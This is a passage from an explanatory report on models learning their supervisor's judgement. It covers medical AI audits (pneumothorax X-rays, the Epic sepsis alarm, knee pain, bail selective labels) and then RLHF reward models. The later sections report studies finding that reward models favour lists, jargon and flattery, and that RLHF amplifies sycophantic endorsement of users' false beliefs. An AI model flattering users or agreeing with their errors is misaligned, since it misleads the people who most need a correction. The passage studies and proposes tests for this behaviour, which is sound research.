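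For the second step, the hospital selects X-rays taken before anyone had treated the pneumothorax. It should exclude patients who had recently had a drain removed. Radiologists then read the images without seeing the product's score or the original report. They should also read a random sample of X-rays that both the doctor and the product had called clear. If they find no pneumothorax in 300 of these, the true rate of missed cases among such X-rays is probably below 1%.

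This step needs more patients than many hospitals have. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points, the auditor needs roughly 200 untreated cases. Several hospitals could pool their data, as long as each supplies patients both with and without pneumothorax. Earlier decisions still affect which patients are included, since somebody ordered every X-ray. X-rays taken for another reason, such as a check before surgery, give a closer estimate of how well the product detects a pneumothorax that nobody suspects.

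The auditor then compares patients with and without pneumothorax, matched on scanner type, view, department and priority. The hip fracture study showed how far an AUC can fall under this test, and why the matched AUC does not estimate accuracy for ordinary patients. If the AUC falls sharply, the auditor can match on one marker at a time to find which is responsible.

The workflow-only baseline is a simple statistical model that predicts pneumothorax from the records without the image. It must exclude anything staff recorded after seeing the X-ray. The auditor compares its AUC with that of a second model that uses the same records plus the product's score. If the records alone reach 0.85 and adding the product raises this to 0.86, the hospital is paying for information it mostly already had. AUC can hide double counting, so the auditor should also check whether the predicted probabilities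 match the actual rates of disease.

Regulators could ask manufacturers to do the middle three steps before approval, because manufacturers can collect cases from many hospitals. But only the hospital using the model can say how its own staff work and when that changes.

The hospital should repeat the audit when it buys scanners, rewrites its request form, changes its policy on drains or receives a new version of the product. It also needs some readings that the product has not influenced. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. If radiologists enter their first reading before they see the score, at least for a random sample of patients, the hospital can see how often the product changes their minds and in which direction. Those first readings can also serve as labels for the next audit.

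## When the supervisor's judgement is the training signal

A radiologist's first reading makes a better label than a reading the product has influenced, but a model trained on first readings still learns to predict the radiologist's judgement. The same is true of any model that learns from a supervisor, meaning the person or process whose judgements supply the labels or feedback. This includes language models, which developers train partly on people's ratings.

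The supervisor decides which cases to examine, how to record them and what counts as a correct answer. Training rewards the model for matching those answers. If the input contains traces of the supervisor's thinking, the model can score well by using them, and an ordinary test won't reveal this because the same supervisor labelled the test cases. Agreement with the supervisor is therefore weak evidence that a model has any independent knowledge.

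Scoring models against the supervisor's judgement can even favour the worse model. Suppose a radiologist is right about 90% of X-rays. One model copies the radiologist perfectly, mistakes included. Another relies only on signs of disease, is right 95% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the radiologist's. Scored against the radiologist's labels, the copy gets 100%. The better model gets 86%, because it matches the radiologist only when both are right (0.90 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05). In the 14% of cases where it disagrees with the radiologist, it is right about two times in three. A second opinion is useful only when it differs from the first, so the copy would add nothing to the radiologist's reading.

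### Cases with no outcome

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes cases where the supervisor also controls which outcomes anyone observes. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant, so the data contain no outcome for anyone the judge detained.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical written files. In court, half make a good impression on the judge and half make a bad one, and nobody records which.

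| Impression on the judge | Defendants | Would fail to return | Released | Released and failed to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 50 (10%) | 450 | 45 |
| Bad | 500 | 200 (40%) | 50 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 500 | 65 (13%) |

A model trained on the files of released defendants will predict a 13% risk for everyone. A test on other released defendants will confirm that figure. But 185 of the 500 detained defendants, or 37%, would have failed to return. If the court trusts the model and releases everyone with this file, the failure rate will be 25%, almost twice the prediction.

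In medicine the error is often in the opposite direction, because doctors test the patients who look ill, and the untested ones are healthier than their records suggest. Verification bias in the biopsy example has the same structure. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that in both settings the evaluation data come from the decision system people are trying to improve.

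### Two radiologists and the public labels

Even when somebody did examine the patient, the label may not match what the supervisor concluded. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 study that found large losses of accuracy between collections, two radiologists also checked labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They reviewed 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels, and recorded whether they agreed.

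| Label | MIMIC-CXR, two radiologists | CheXpert, two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall agreement, averaged with equal weight for rare and common labels, was between 49% and 59%. Weighting the MIMIC-CXR figures by how often each label occurred in the study's data raises agreement to about 70%, mostly because so many images have no finding, but agreement on the disease labels is still poor.

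The researchers then checked the original reports for the images where at least one radiologist had disagreed with the label. The report supported the disagreeing radiologist in 64 of 70 cases in CheXpert, and in 61 of a little over 70 in MIMIC-CXR. Many of the errors had therefore arisen when a program turned the report into a label, not when the original radiologist wrote the report.

Such an error can produce a label that matches the clinician's suspicion even though the radiologist rejected it. In one example, a patient with lymphoma and a fever had an X-ray "to evaluate for pneumonia". The radiologist wrote that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the program misread the negative statement and labelled the image as pneumonia.

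The two radiologists also disagreed about whether the label was right in about a fifth of cases. Usually one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the disease. With only two readers and 20 images per label, the figures for individual diseases are rough. But a model that scores highly against these labels has matched a program's reading of a radiologist's opinion, and both the reading and the opinion can be wrong.

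*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that nobody can detect biased labels from observational data alone, though a different health outcome can sometimes expose them. One study of sepsis and one of knee pain found ways to separate the clinician's judgement from the patient's condition.

### A sepsis alarm before anyone had acted

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm sold with a widely used American health-records system, calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's early predictions were poor, as described at the start of this account. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved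 sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The usual test counts every prediction made before the criteria are met, so it includes many made after staff had started to act. Kamran and colleagues calculated the alarm's performance with three cut-offs.

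| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital, so an alert at that stage did not help staff identify who had it.

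Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may have come from the earlier cut-off leaving less data of every kind, not only from losing the clinicians' hints. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Taken at face value, 0.09 of the alarm's loss of 0.15 could be due to the earlier cut-off, and the remaining 0.06 to the alarm's use of what clinicians had done.

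The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results. Each patient's score was their highest before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas patients without sepsis had a median stay of 86 hours, so the alarm could have had far more chances to give them a high score. This might explain why an AUC was slightly below 0.5.

Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the alarm's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Wiens and Epic could both be right, because an alarm that only repeats one doctor's suspicion may still help if it prompts a busy colleague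 to act. However, that benefit would come from better communication, and the AUC of 0.87 would not measure it.

### Pain instead of grades

Pierson and colleagues changed the training label in a 2021 study of knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade the disease from an X-ray, and the grade can affect who is offered surgery. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grading scale may miss something in the knee.

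A network trained on radiologists' grades could not help decide between these explanations, because it would learn to miss whatever the radiologists miss. Pierson's team instead trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. As measures of severity, the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

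The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the official grades left out. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses the study as a rare case of researchers building an algorithm to reduce a health disparity, whereas most earlier work had looked for disparities that algorithms cause.

Changing the label doesn't remove every shortcut. The X-rays came from the same American osteoarthritis study that Hill's team used to predict whether patients avoided beer, so a network trained on pain can also pick up traces of the clinic. A pain score is also a judgement, but the patient who gives it did not see the X-ray and was not trying to agree with the radiologist, so it is a useful check on the radiologist's grade.

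### What reward models have learned

Developers of language models often have no outcome to use as a label. If someone asks for advice on a difficult letter, no test like a biopsy can settle which of two drafts is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

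A reward model is thus designed to model the supervisor, and the question is which features of an answer it uses to do so. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train several leading reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, the raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A program that always picked the answer with the list would therefore agree with the raters on almost two thirds of those pairs without using the answers' content.

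To test how reward models respond to such features, the team rewrote answers so that they differed mainly in one respect, such as length or the use of lists. They then tested four reward models trained on that collection and three general language models acting as judges. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features tested, their choice differed from the majority choice of three human raters in 39.4% of cases.

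People and reward models both liked lists, so their choices there were fairly close. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the training pairs where only one answer had it, perhaps because those answers were better in other ways. When the rewriting changed only the jargon, people often preferred the plain version, so the reward models had learned to favor a feature that accompanied approval without causing it.

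Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art, on questions with known answers. They kept only the questions where a model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

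The oldest of the five models preferred long answers, as earlier research would suggest. Several newer ones preferred short answers, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and the curation seems to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues also found something resembling a hospital signature. Each reward model gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings.

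### Do raters prefer agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence against the simple account that raters like flattery and models have learned to supply it. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated the user's claims, and compared the answers people preferred with those they rejected in three large collections.

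| Collection | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Preferred answer less validating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether a reward model learns to favour agreement therefore depends on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

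The training data can still cause harm. Users are often right, so raters often have good reason to choose answers that agree with them. But a reward model can learn from those choices that agreement itself earns approval, a risk Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise. Agreement would then be a shortcut that fails the users who most need a correction.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds another possible source of bias, the rater's state at the time of rating, and proposes an audit to look for it. A dataset that contains only the choices would not record that state, much as an X-ray archive does not record why the doctor was worried.

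### From a mild preference to a strong habit

A classifier that learns from a doctor's labels mostly reproduces the doctor's habits. RLHF can exaggerate them, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the standard method, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference between their rewards:

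probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward 1 − reward 2))

Suppose a user holds a false belief, and raters choose an answer that endorses it over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The reward model will fit this with a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In the idealised version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the odds of an endorsing answer are then multiplied by e^(β × 0.41), where β is how hard training pushes for reward. If the language model endorsed the belief 20% of the time beforehand and β is 5:

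new odds = 0.25 × 1.5⁵ = 1.90, a probability of 65%

If the raters had instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same training would have reduced endorsement from 20% to about 3%. A modest preference among raters can therefore determine whether training makes an error less common or more common.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score endorsing a user's error above correcting it. They used questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The team then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers rose, endorsement became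 more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average reward and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

Fixing one bias at a time may not solve the problem. Fein's team could reduce the effects of length and hedging by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal numbers. But the same method could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

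In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty on length made a small language model's answers shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these problems arose when they trained the same model without the penalty. Hill had seen something similar with knee X-rays, where blocking one cue led a network to use another. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

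Replacing human raters with an AI doesn't obviously help either. The language models that Bharadwaj's team used as judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of an AI that was following written principles. The principles explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the fitted reward still favoured it.

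### How far clinicians and raters are alike

The comparison between medical labels and AI oversight is strongest when the data record only that somebody approved. A rater who prefers a confident summary of a long document without reading it is much like a radiologist whose report reflects the imaging request. In both cases, training rewards the model for matching an impression, and no later event in the dataset contradicts that impression.

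It is much weaker where someone can check the answer without relying on an opinion. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so wording, politeness, length and agreement with the user make no difference. Similarly, a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a reward of this kind favours wrong answers, the check was badly specified. People still have to judge what to check, so a program can pass every test and fail at something nobody tested.

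The medical models also have less information about their supervisors than a language model may have. A hip fracture network has only what radiologists' habits leave in pixels and labels. Language models learn from huge amounts of text written by and about people, and they can adapt an answer to its reader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them and found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This doesn't show that the models represent their raters during training or try to please them, but it does mean that the medical cases are a poor guide to what a system with a detailed model of its overseer would do. The medical cases do establish that a model can come to depend on its supervisor's judgement without understanding the supervisor, and without anyone intending it.

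Expert judgement is still often the best signal available. Many diseases can't be confirmed by biopsy, and waiting years for outcomes has drawbacks too. The public X-ray labels that were checked would have been clearly better if they had matched the radiologists' reports more closely. Agniel's study of laboratory tests also showed how much a doctor's decision to order a test at 4 am can reveal about a patient.

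*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) extends the idea by using experts' consistent decisions to fill in unobserved outcomes. If every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, perhaps the model should learn from that. The method depends on experts being consistent because of their expertise, and even then their consistency can teach a model the wrong cue, as chest drains did. Where it isn't clear that the experts are right, the paper therefore suggests using the method only for evaluation.

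The reply holds for a model meant to stand in for an expert. A clinic with no radiologist would benefit from a model that imitates one well, provided it works without the clues that a radiologist's colleagues leave in the image. But the reply fails for a model meant to check the expert, because an imitation repeats the mistakes that the check is supposed to find.

### Records, random cases and outcomes

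Some of the protection takes little effort, but it has to start when the data are collected. *From Constitutions to Control* notes that preference labels record which answer somebody preferred but not why. They also seldom record why anyone reviewed the case. A reviewer could note whether it came from a complaint, an automatic filter, a random draw or a colleague's hunch. For health data, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that documentation state who chose the labels and how, and highlight those that depended on individual discretion. With that information, an analyst can at least attempt the matching and weighting that epidemiologists use against confounding by indication.

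Reviewers should see some cases chosen at random. Suppose a company's assistant holds 10,000 conversations, 300 of which contain a serious error. Users complain about 200 conversations, and half of those complaints are justified. If staff review only complaints, they will find 100 errors and miss the other 200, which are likely to include the flattering errors, since people rarely complain about being told they are right. A random sample of 500 conversations from the 9,800 without a complaint would contain about 10 errors, enough to estimate that roughly 1% to 4% of such conversations have one. It would be unethical for a hospital to withhold scans at random from patients who need them, but it can have extra radiologists read a random sample of the scans it already has.

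When the outcome later becomes known, it should count for more than the supervisor's original approval. Later events show whether a forecast was right, and a later scan may show a collapsed lung that everybody missed. Outcomes also need careful interpretation, because what people do in the meantime affects them. Intensive treatment, for example, may have changed the outcomes of the pneumonia patients with asthma.

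The most informative test usually comes before the supervisor has acted. Kamran's team had timestamps, so it could discard every prediction made after the first order. The equivalent moment in a conversation with a language model is before the user reveals an opinion. An evaluator can ask the same question with no opinion attached, then with a correct opinion, then with a wrong one, and see whether the answer follows the evidence or the user's opinion.

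That test has to be repeated after each round of training, on the new model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of old answers cannot show whether training has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. They recommend tracking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.
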